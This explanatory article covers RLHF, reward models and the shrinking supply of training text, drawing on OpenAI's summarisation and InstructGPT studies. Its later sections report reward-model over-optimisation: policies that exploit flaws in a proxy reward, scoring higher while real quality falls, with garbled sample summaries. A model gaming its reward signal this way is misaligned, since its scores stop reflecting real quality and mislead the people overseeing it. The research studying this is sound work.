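# Reward models and human feedback as a way to improve language models when new text runs short

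## The supply of text, and what a reward model is

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by drawing from them. Developers build one in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict what comes next at each point in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The later stages, called post-training, turn this base model into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Post-training often relies on human feedback. People compare the model's answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then use the reward model's scores to select and improve what the language model writes.

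Developers adopted human feedback and reward models mainly to make language models behave as people would like. The method now also attracts interest because pretraining uses text much faster than people write it. If new text runs short, developers will have to rely more on other kinds of human effort, and judgements of a model's answers are among the cheapest to collect.

### How much text there is

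Models read text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words; a token corresponds to about 0.8 English words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 at that position, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Lower loss is better, and some developers report it as log-perplexity. Pretraining could grow to trillions of tokens because the next token in the text serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything.

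For a given amount of computation, language models perform best when trained on around 20 tokens for each of their parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Under that rule, the ideal amount of text grows with the square root of the computation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by 3%. With that growth in computation, the ideal amount of text doubles each year.

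The best-known estimate of the stock comes from Epoch AI, a research group. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They forecast that developers will be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval).

The estimate of about 300 trillion usable tokens adjusts for both quality and repetition. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in a paper they later rewrote around this estimate, started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. At some 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which accounted for the uncertainty in each number, gave a median of 510 trillion. They then made two adjustments. Much web text is too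 poor to help, and experiments with filters led them to believe that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it, once duplicates were removed, without significant harm to the model. A model can also benefit from reading the same text several times, though by less each time, so they allowed repetition to multiply the stock by up to five. As an illustration, a fifth of 510 trillion tokens, counted three times, is about 300 trillion, which would mean the estimate includes only around 100 trillion distinct tokens.

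Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, trained on 15 trillion tokens. If training sets doubled every year from there, they would pass 300 trillion tokens a little over four years later, close to the paper's median date of 2028. To get a model that is cheaper to run, developers can overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text than the 20-token rule recommends. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that overtraining by a factor of five would use up the stock sooner, by 2027.

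A forecast of this sort depends heavily on its assumptions. In an earlier version, *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. Two findings, rather than a comparable growth in the amount of text written, then raised the estimated supply. Well-filtered web pages turned out to train models at least as well as books and papers, which raised the estimated stock of good text fivefold, and allowing for repeated training on the same text raised it by a further factor of two to five.

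Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* kept the range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens and judged it plausible that developers would exhaust general public text before 2027. It also argued that they were unlikely to run out of training data as a whole by 2030. Images, audio and video might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more. The group's earlier *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* had put the total with those media at 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens. The range is wide because it is uncertain how much material exists, how much of it is good enough, how many times a model can usefully train on it, and how many tokens it takes to encode a picture or a second of video. Models can also write training material, which is most useful where a program can check it, as in mathematics and coding.

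The estimate is a forecast about new human text, not about when progress will end. Whether pretraining has stalled is a separate question, on which OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2026 provide evidence. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that even with the stock fixed at 300 trillion tokens, developers could keep enlarging their models and gain the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in well-balanced computation before the benefit levelled off. Better methods can get more out of the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, researchers limited the training data to 200 million tokens but set no limit on computation. They combined larger models with ensembles, which are groups of models that pool their predictions, and reached a loss that they estimated the standard recipe would need about five times as much data to match.

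Paying people to write more does not solve the shortage of text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year. Their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars, for an amount of text of the same order of magnitude as the free web crawl that developers already have. Paid human effort has to go into something other than bulk text to make a difference.

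### Demonstrations and comparisons

After pretraining, people contribute training data in two main forms. A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. A comparison is a person's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt, usually both written by the model.

Demonstrations are still new text, but they target the behavior developers want. Developers train on them with the same next-token loss as before, and a modest number will teach a base model to answer a question when it might otherwise have continued with more questions. But in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that good demonstrations are slow and expensive to write, that they become outdated when developers change their minds about how the model should behave, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness seldom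 have one correct answer to copy. Imitation also limits quality, since a model that imitated the writers perfectly would produce answers only as good as theirs. The loss also doesn't account for what matters in an answer, so an unexpected synonym can raise it as much as a wrong date.

Comparing answers takes less work than writing one. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to several models, a person asked who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, a choice that required a little knowledge and no writing. The label records only which answer won, and it would take many more choices to tell whether the person preferred it for the correct name, its length or the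 polite caution at the end.

The method rests on the intuition that people can judge answers better than they can write them. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert calls this one of the core reasons such data works, but adds that the chosen answer need not be good. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the label shows only that one was less wrong than the other. A model can still learn from such comparisons, but they don't necessarily contain correct answers.

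Interfaces for collecting human comparisons often ask how strongly the person prefers one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, and developers commonly reduce the reply to a win or loss before training. The answers should come from the model in training or a closely related one, because models write differently and a reward model is most reliable on the sort of text it has seen. Each round of improvement therefore requires new comparisons. Lambert describes a smaller contract with a data supplier as costing about $500,000 and running for six weeks, with a good part of the early batches discarded. People's choices also bias the data toward longer answers, certain formatting, openings that sound right, and agreement with the person.

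Half a million dollars for comparisons is very little beside the wages of ten million writers, but each comparison also provides less information. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, while a written answer of 300 words gives the model about 375 tokens to predict. By that count, comparisons look like worse value. The argument for them is that they judge answers the model itself writes, including its mistakes, whereas a demonstration shows an answer the model might never have come close to writing. A reward model can also extend these judgements to answers that no person has read.

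### From choices to a score

Developers usually make a reward model from a pretrained language model. They replace its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with a layer that produces a single number, the score. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, for instance, a list of 4,096 numbers can represent a prompt together with its answer, and the new layer computes the score as a weighted sum of that list. Training on comparisons then adjusts those weights, and generally the rest of the network too.

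A reward model can learn from a few thousand human comparisons because it starts from a network pretrained on an enormous amount of human text. The comparisons alone could not teach a network what a president is or how a polite sentence is worded, but pretraining has already supplied features of that sort. The comparisons only have to show which of those features go with a response being chosen.

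Scores have to connect with choices somehow, and the usual link is a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 0.73, a lead of two gives 0.88, a lead of three 0.95. Training looks for the scores under which the choices people made were as probable as possible, which is the same as making this loss small, averaged over all the comparisons:

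loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The reward model's loss has the same form as the pretraining loss. Both are the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, which is the next token in pretraining and a person's choice in reward modeling.

Suppose the reward model, partway through training, scores the Ramaphosa answer (A) at 1.2 and the Zuma answer (B) at 0.2. A's one-point lead gives a predicted probability of 0.73 that a person picks A. If the person did pick A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person picked B, which had a predicted probability of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31. Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, and the strength of the adjustment equals one minus the probability given to the actual choice. If the person picked A, the strength is 0.27 and the lead widens a little. If the person picked B, it is 0.73 and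 the lead narrows much more. A pair therefore has less effect on training as the reward model gets better at predicting it.

Although each label records only a win or a loss, the scores can still express how strong a preference is, because people disagree. Suppose a hundred people judge this pair and 73 choose A. If A scores one point higher, the average loss is 0.58. A two-point lead reduces the loss on the 73 judgments for A but adds more in total on the other 27, so the average rises to 0.67. With no lead, it is 0.69. The average loss is lowest when the score gap matches the split in judgments. Real datasets rarely show one pair to a hundred people, so the reward model pools evidence across pairs that it represents similarly.

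The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so 101.2 and 100.2 would do exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.2. Scores therefore have no natural zero, and because people compare answers only within a prompt, we can't tell from the data whether a 3 on one question is better than a 2 on another. The formula also places all answers to a prompt on a single scale, so no set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which people on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If half of the people strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the fitted scores come out equal, just as they would for two answers that nobody could tell apart. Liu and colleagues treat this variation among the people judging as one of the main statistical problems of the field, and a single reward model mostly averages it away.

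### Selecting and training with the score

The simpler way to use a reward model, called best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged. For each prompt, the language model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The more the answers vary, the better this works. It can fail because none of the n answers is good, or because the reward model gives a worse one the highest score.

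Comparing best-of-n with other methods requires a measure of how far it moves the output from what the original model would have written, usually the KL divergence. For each answer the new procedure produces, one divides the answer's probability under that procedure by its probability under the original model, then takes the natural logarithm of the ratio. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the new procedure's answers, and is measured in nats. A value of zero means that the procedure has not changed the probability of any answer.

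For best-of-n the figure has a neat form, and a short derivation shows why. Rank all the answers the model might give to a prompt by their score, and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on that line. The best of n samples falls below u only if all n of them do, which has probability u^n, so the winner's density at u is n·u^(n−1). The ordinary density is 1 everywhere, which makes n·u^(n−1) the very ratio whose logarithm the KL divergence averages. The average comes to

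KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 that is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. If some do, the formula gives an upper limit. The winner's average position on the line is n/(n + 1).

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence, in nats | Average position of the winner, by the reward model's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67th percentile |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80th percentile |
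| 16 | 1.84 | 94th percentile |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98th percentile |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6th percentile |

Most of the gain comes from the first few samples. Going from one answer to 16 lifts the average winner from the 50th percentile to the 94th, and the next 240 samples add less than six points. The compute required grows in proportion to n, and the provider needs it again for every prompt. Moving the output by 10 nats this way would take about 60,000 samples per answer.

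The other use is to change the language model itself, so that it writes high-scoring answers at the first attempt. In this setting the model goes by the name of the policy: a probability distribution π over answers y to a prompt x. Training repeatedly draws answers from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the parameters so that answers with high scores become more probable. The whole procedure, from comparisons to reward model to adjusted policy, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its standard objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

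E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the policy's answers to the training prompts. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, typically after it had learned from demonstrations. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the policy's divergence from that copy, averaged over the same prompts, and τ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for diverging.

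Without the first term, the best policy is the reference model, so nothing improves. Without the second term, the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever answer the reward model scores highest, even if that answer is a strange sentence that the reward model has scored wrongly. Liu and colleagues say the main reason for the penalty is that a policy free to drift can exploit weaknesses in an imperfect reward model instead of getting better. The penalty also keeps some variety in what the model writes. It cannot correct a wrong score, and over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, can still happen.

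The South African pair shows the balance between score and penalty. Suppose its two answers are the only ones possible, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and τ is 1. Without training, the average score is 0.7 and there is no penalty. A policy that always gave answer A would raise the score to 1.2, but its divergence from the reference model would be 0.69 nats, leaving a total of 0.51, worse than no training. The best policy gives A with probability 0.73. Its average score is 0.93 and its divergence is 0.11, for a total of 0.82. If τ is 0.1, the penalty for the same divergence is a tenth as large, and the best policy almost always gives A. Developers can therefore set τ lower the more they trust their reward model.

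In general, the policy that maximises the objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales the results to add up to one. In practice, developers only approximate this policy, commonly with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change at each update. A related method, direct preference optimisation, trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

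Because the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's existing probabilities, an answer that model would never give stays at zero however highly the reward model scores it, and an answer it gives once in a million attempts will hardly ever come up in training to be rewarded. Best-of-n has the same limit. If one answer in ten is right, 16 samples will include a right one 81% of the time, but if one in a thousand is right, they will include one only 1.6% of the time. New text can give a model information it had no way of knowing, while judgements on its answers can make it more likely to use what it already has. It is not obvious in advance how much unused ability a pretrained model contains, or how long a reward model built on a limited number of human choices stays a reliable guide to it. Developers have been studying this since 2020 in summaries, chat and mathematics, to find out how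 far judgements on a model's own answers can replace new text.

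## OpenAI's summarisation and instruction models, 2020 to 2022: small models beat larger ones

Much of the early evidence for human feedback in language models comes from two OpenAI experiments. The first trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and the second trained them to follow instructions from OpenAI's customers. In both, people preferred the output of a small model trained on human comparisons of outputs to the output of a much larger model trained without them. Neither experiment tested whether an hour of judging outputs improves a model more than an hour of careful writing, which is the question that matters most if new text runs short.

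### Summaries of Reddit posts, 2020

Many Reddit users end a long post with a short summary marked TL;DR, for "too long; didn't read". These summaries are free examples of summarisation. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, filtered about three million such posts down to 123,169. They kept only posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, so that length would affect the results less. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships.

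The team used models built like GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and pretrained them on 200 to 300 billion tokens. They then trained each model to imitate the posters' own summaries. These supervised models were the starting point for the later steps and the baseline for comparison.

OpenAI recruited people, called labellers, through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, and paid them by the hour to compare summaries of posts. A labeller first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have cleared up. The labeller then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The team collected 64,832 comparisons in batches. As the project went on, it retrained the reward model on all the labels so far and used the improved models to generate new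 summaries.

In the last step, reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation, the language model wrote a million summaries for the reward model to score. The final policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, ended up 14 nats from its starting point. Best-of-n would need more than three million samples per post to move that far. But this distance overstates the benefit of reinforcement learning, because when the team matched the two methods on average score, labellers found the summaries about equally good, even though reinforcement learning had moved the model further.

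Labellers compared each model's summaries with the ones the posters had written. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The figure for the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model was about 70%.

Part of this gain came from the feedback models writing longer summaries within the limit. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted the labellers' choices from the source of each summary and the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate the result for summaries of equal length. The preference for the feedback models fell by about five percentage points. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback and imitation models.

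The models' training also transferred to news articles, which neither the imitation step nor the comparisons had covered. On a seven-point scale, labellers gave the larger feedback model's news summaries an average of 5.25, compared with 4.41 for those of a supervised model of the same size trained on the same Reddit posts. Summaries from a third model of that size, trained directly on news summaries, averaged 5.40 but were about 70% longer. The news test was undemanding, since copying the first three sentences of the article scored 6.23, higher than any model's summaries.

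The experiment lacked an important baseline, a model trained to imitate good summaries that labellers had spent the same thousands of hours writing instead of comparing. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that this was too expensive. Their supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written. The result shows that comparisons added a great deal to free demonstrations of mixed quality, but leaves open how well the models would have done if the labour spent on the 64,832 comparisons had gone into writing summaries.

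### Instructions from customers, 2022

The largest version of GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Like other base models, it often continued an instruction instead of answering it. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story prompts.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT. Most of their prompts came from customers trying earlier versions on OpenAI's website. About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the models' answers. They also wrote many of the first prompts, because few customers were typing plain instructions at that point.

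| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied | Computation for the 175-billion-parameter model, in petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (GPT-3) | – | Existing text | 3,640 |
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | A written answer to each prompt | 4.9 |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine answers to each prompt | Not given separately |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Prompts only | 60 |

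A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a quadrillion operations per second. The demonstration and reinforcement learning runs together used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. Policies of every size used the same reward model, which had 6 billion parameters.

The amount of new writing was small too. Demonstrations averaged 38 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. Together, they came to about 620,000 tokens, or half a million words, including those the team held back for validation.

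Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

GPT-3 was a weak baseline without examples in its prompt, however. When it was given a few examples of good answers before each request, InstructGPT's win rate against it at 175 billion parameters fell to 71%, so a better prompt could achieve some of what feedback did. Against a 175-billion-parameter model trained on the demonstrations alone, InstructGPT won about 73% of the time, which is the best measure of what the comparisons added.

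Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 separately on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Labellers rated both models slightly below one trained on only some 13,000 human-written demonstrations, without any training on comparisons. The demonstrations helped more because they were closer to what customers asked for. The public collections consisted mostly of tasks a program can mark, such as classification and questions with short answers, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests. Customers mainly wanted the model to write something or come up with ideas.

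Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some tasks. The table gives scores on four standard tests, where higher is better. Each test's prompt included worked examples. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. In SQuAD and DROP, it answers questions about a passage, and DROP's questions often require counting or arithmetic.

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | 175 billion, reinforcement learning without pretraining text | InstructGPT, 175 billion |
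|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuAD (version 2) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

To fix this, the team also trained the model during reinforcement learning to predict passages from GPT-3's original training set, using eight passages for every answer the model wrote. This restored the scores on SQuAD and HellaSwag and recovered much of the loss on the other two benchmarks, with little effect on labellers' preferences. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model worked less well. Even at a hundred times the usual strength, it failed to restore the scores of the small model the team tested. Post-training therefore still relied on human-written text, but that text did not have to be new.

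The fix was only partial when the prompt contained no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and InstructGPT scored 15.2. The model trained on demonstrations alone scored 15.8, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause of the lower score.

### Why comparisons might use human effort well

There are three main arguments for using comparisons: judging an answer is easier than writing one, a reward model can score answers that nobody has read, and the judgements cover mistakes the model itself makes.

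A year after the Reddit study, OpenAI tested the claim about judging and writing in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). The same trained labellers wrote demonstration summaries and compared summaries of short sections of books, and the researchers plotted model quality against the human time spent on each dataset. Comparisons were three times as fast to collect. The two kinds of data were about equally effective at around 5,000 to 10,000 demonstrations, but beyond 10,000 to 20,000, further comparisons were far more efficient than further demonstrations. The Reddit study lacked this baseline. The result supports adding comparisons to a good stock of demonstrations, but not doing without demonstrations, because reinforcement learning started from a model already trained on some.

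With very little data, demonstrations can work better than comparisons. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) describes a test in which one of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and also judged 500 pairs of answers from Mistral 7B, a small open model. Training on the four demonstrations gave better results for that person than training on the 500 comparisons. Comparisons helped more when the pairs came from a model already trained on the demonstrations, but it still took more than 500 of them to match the demonstrations. The test used a small sample and one person's tastes, but the result has a plausible explanation. If a model never writes the way someone wants, both answers in a pair are far off, so choosing between them gives little information about what the person wants, while a demonstration shows it directly.

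Research on robots also suggests collecting demonstrations first and comparisons second, as OpenAI did. In simulations for *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a robot learned what its user wanted faster from one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons than from the comparisons alone, or from the same data with the comparisons first. Neither kind of data is always more informative, however. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) presents a simple environment in which changing a few settings reverses which kind is more informative.

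The Reddit study supported the claim about scoring new answers well. People had read at most 130,000 summaries, counting two for each comparison, while the reward model scored a million in a single training run. The ratio was smaller for InstructGPT. Contractors had ranked somewhere between 130,000 and 300,000 answers, and a training run used 256,000. However, the same reward model could be used for many runs, and it scored the policy's answers as the policy changed, which would have been impractical for people.

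The reward models' scores were about as reliable as one more labeller's judgement. The InstructGPT reward model predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers whose data it was trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. But a reward model's mistakes are more harmful than a labeller's, because they are repeated consistently and training rewards the policy for exploiting them. In the Reddit study, the larger reward model scored summaries that people had edited to improve them above the originals almost as often as other people preferred them. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model favoured it only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. Training on that reward model can therefore push a policy towards longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues also found that optimising too hard for an earlier reward model's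 score made the summaries worse.

The human judgements were only partly about the model's own mistakes. In the Reddit study, about 44% of the comparisons were between a model's summary and the poster's, and a little under a quarter included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons also involved answers from models trained only on demonstrations. The reward models were therefore trained on many of the mistakes the policies started with, but fewer of those that appeared during reinforcement learning.

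### How much a comparison tells the model

Disagreement between labellers brings a comparison below its maximum of one bit. Suppose two labellers each pick the answer that the group as a whole would prefer with probability p, and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

For an agreement of 73%, close to the figure in both OpenAI studies, p is about 0.84. The information that such a label gives about the group's preference is

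1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which comes to 0.36 bits. The calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard. If 46% of pairs were obvious and the labellers tossed a coin on the others, they would also agree 73% of the time, and the average label would carry 0.46 bits. Independent errors are a generous assumption, too. Labellers who share a weakness for long answers will agree with each other about them, and that agreement says nothing about quality.

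At 0.36 bits each, the 64,832 Reddit comparisons carried about 23,000 bits, or less than three kilobytes, about the size of a page of plain text. For InstructGPT, ranking nine answers yielded 36 pairs. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, or about half a bit per pair, even if the labeller makes no mistakes. The pairs overlap so heavily that the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them together as if they were separate comparisons. The team solved this by training on all the pairs from a prompt at once.

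Comparisons also become less informative as the model improves, because its answers become harder to tell apart. In the Reddit study, labellers agreed 71% of the time on pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model and 60% of the time (with a standard error of six points) on pairs from the feedback model of the same size. If the 60% figure is accurate, each label gives only about 0.16 bits of information. More labels also bring diminishing returns. Each doubling of the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the reward model's size raised it by 1.8. One response is to choose pairs likely to teach the reward model more.

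A demonstration contains far more information than a comparison. If a model assigns each actual next token a probability of one quarter, each token carries two bits, so an average 38-token demonstration carries 76 bits, as much as about 210 comparisons.

Bits are a poor measure of value, however, because most of a demonstration's bits concern the choice of words, while a comparison's fraction of a bit concerns only which answer people prefer. Written comments fall somewhere between the two, since people can use them to explain what is wrong with an answer. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), researchers used 100 such comments to produce improved summaries and trained a model on the results. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, give or take five points, compared with 44% for a model trained on the unimproved summaries.

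The other reason a few kilobytes of feedback can have a large effect is that pretraining has already taught the model most of what it needs. Picking one habit out of a thousand that a model already has takes ten bits, or about 28 comparisons if every pair is as informative as possible. The model then applies that habit across prompts, so a rule as short as "answer the question that the user asked" changes almost every response.

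GPT-3's behavior fits this account. Ouyang and colleagues showed it a piece of code and asked what a particular list in it was for. In the sample they printed, GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options, but over repeated attempts it answered the question about half the time. It already had the ability, and training only had to make it use that ability more consistently. InstructGPT also wrote the French story about the frog, although about 96% of its post-training data was in English. Comparisons in English could hardly have taught it French, which it learned in pretraining, but they could teach it to write the story. These examples don't settle whether heavier post-training can also add new abilities.

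Comparisons teach a model facts less efficiently than text does. Singling out one name among a million takes 20 bits, or about 55 comparisons at 0.36 bits each, whereas one sentence of text can state the name.

### What the labellers' preference measures

The small InstructGPT had gained little knowledge or skill, judging by its test scores. On HellaSwag it scored 55.9, compared with 55.0 for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 it came from and 79.1 for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, whose answers labellers liked less. On the other three tests it was slightly worse than the model it came from. The small model would often have given customers a more usable reply, but the large one, with a good prompt, would have been better at understanding a difficult passage.

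Feedback did improve accuracy in some respects. When a task supplied all the information a model needed, as in summarising a document, the InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of their answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. That gain reflects a change in behaviour, because the models stuck more closely to the text they were given. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the larger InstructGPT models also gave more answers that were both true and informative. The 1.3-billion-parameter model, however, did slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size.

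Labellers' choices also depended on their instructions. While they were producing the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The researchers had also asked labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspected that this had taught the reward model to favour hedging in general. For example, when the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately, and listed factors such as the cannonball's size, weight and density. It said only later that the pumpkin might be obliterated.

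## Measuring over-optimisation with a simulated judge, 2022 to 2026

The Reddit summarisation study of 2020 gave an early sign that a reward model becomes unreliable when training pushes its score too far. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written. Policies that moved a little improved on the starting model. As policies moved further, labellers' ratings fell while the ratings predicted from the reward model kept rising.

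The paper includes eight samples from a policy that had moved about 250 nats. In one, a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics became a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" the hobby. In all eight, the writer complains of something "negatively effecting" their life, and most end with "pls halp". The samples still convey the rough gist of each post.

Developers therefore need to know how far they can optimise a language model against a reward model before quality falls, and how that limit depends on the number of human judgements used to train the reward model. Finding this out with people is expensive because each measurement requires many new labels.

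### A gold model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a model instead of human judges. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of those labels. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

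The researchers next optimised a policy against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores as they went. The gold score did not influence the optimisation. They shifted and scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and one unit was one standard deviation.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a 12-million-parameter proxy chose from ten sampled answers, it picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. When it chose from a hundred, it picked a sentence about a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. When it chose from 30,000, it picked a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, but the averages over many prompts followed smooth curves.

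### The shape of the curves

Gao and colleagues measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root grows in proportion to the change itself. They found that these two formulas fitted the average gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·ln d)

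The numbers a and b depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it.

Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gain peaks at 1 when d = a/(2b) = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 samples per prompt. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence, in nats | d | Gain, with a = 1 and b = 0.25 |
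|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

In this example, 16 samples per prompt already give 90% of the best possible gain, and it would take 24 million per prompt to lose that gain entirely. The computation best-of-n requires therefore limits the damage it can do. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates.

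For reinforcement learning, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at d = 2.7 (about 7 nats) and falls back to zero at d = 7.4 (about 55 nats). For any a and b, the gain reaches zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, compared with four times for best-of-n. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, but the alternatives the researchers tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

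Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, and the new results matched the formula's predictions.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its gold score also started to fall at a higher divergence. A policy can change in many ways that don't affect quality, and all of them add to the divergence. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

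### Why quality falls

Part of the problem is that picking the answer with the highest proxy score tends to favour answers that the proxy overrated by chance. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus a random error, and that gold scores and errors both follow normal distributions with the same spread. An answer that beats the average by two points on the proxy will then beat it by only one point, on average, in gold score. The proxy score overstates the gain, but more optimisation still brings some real improvement.

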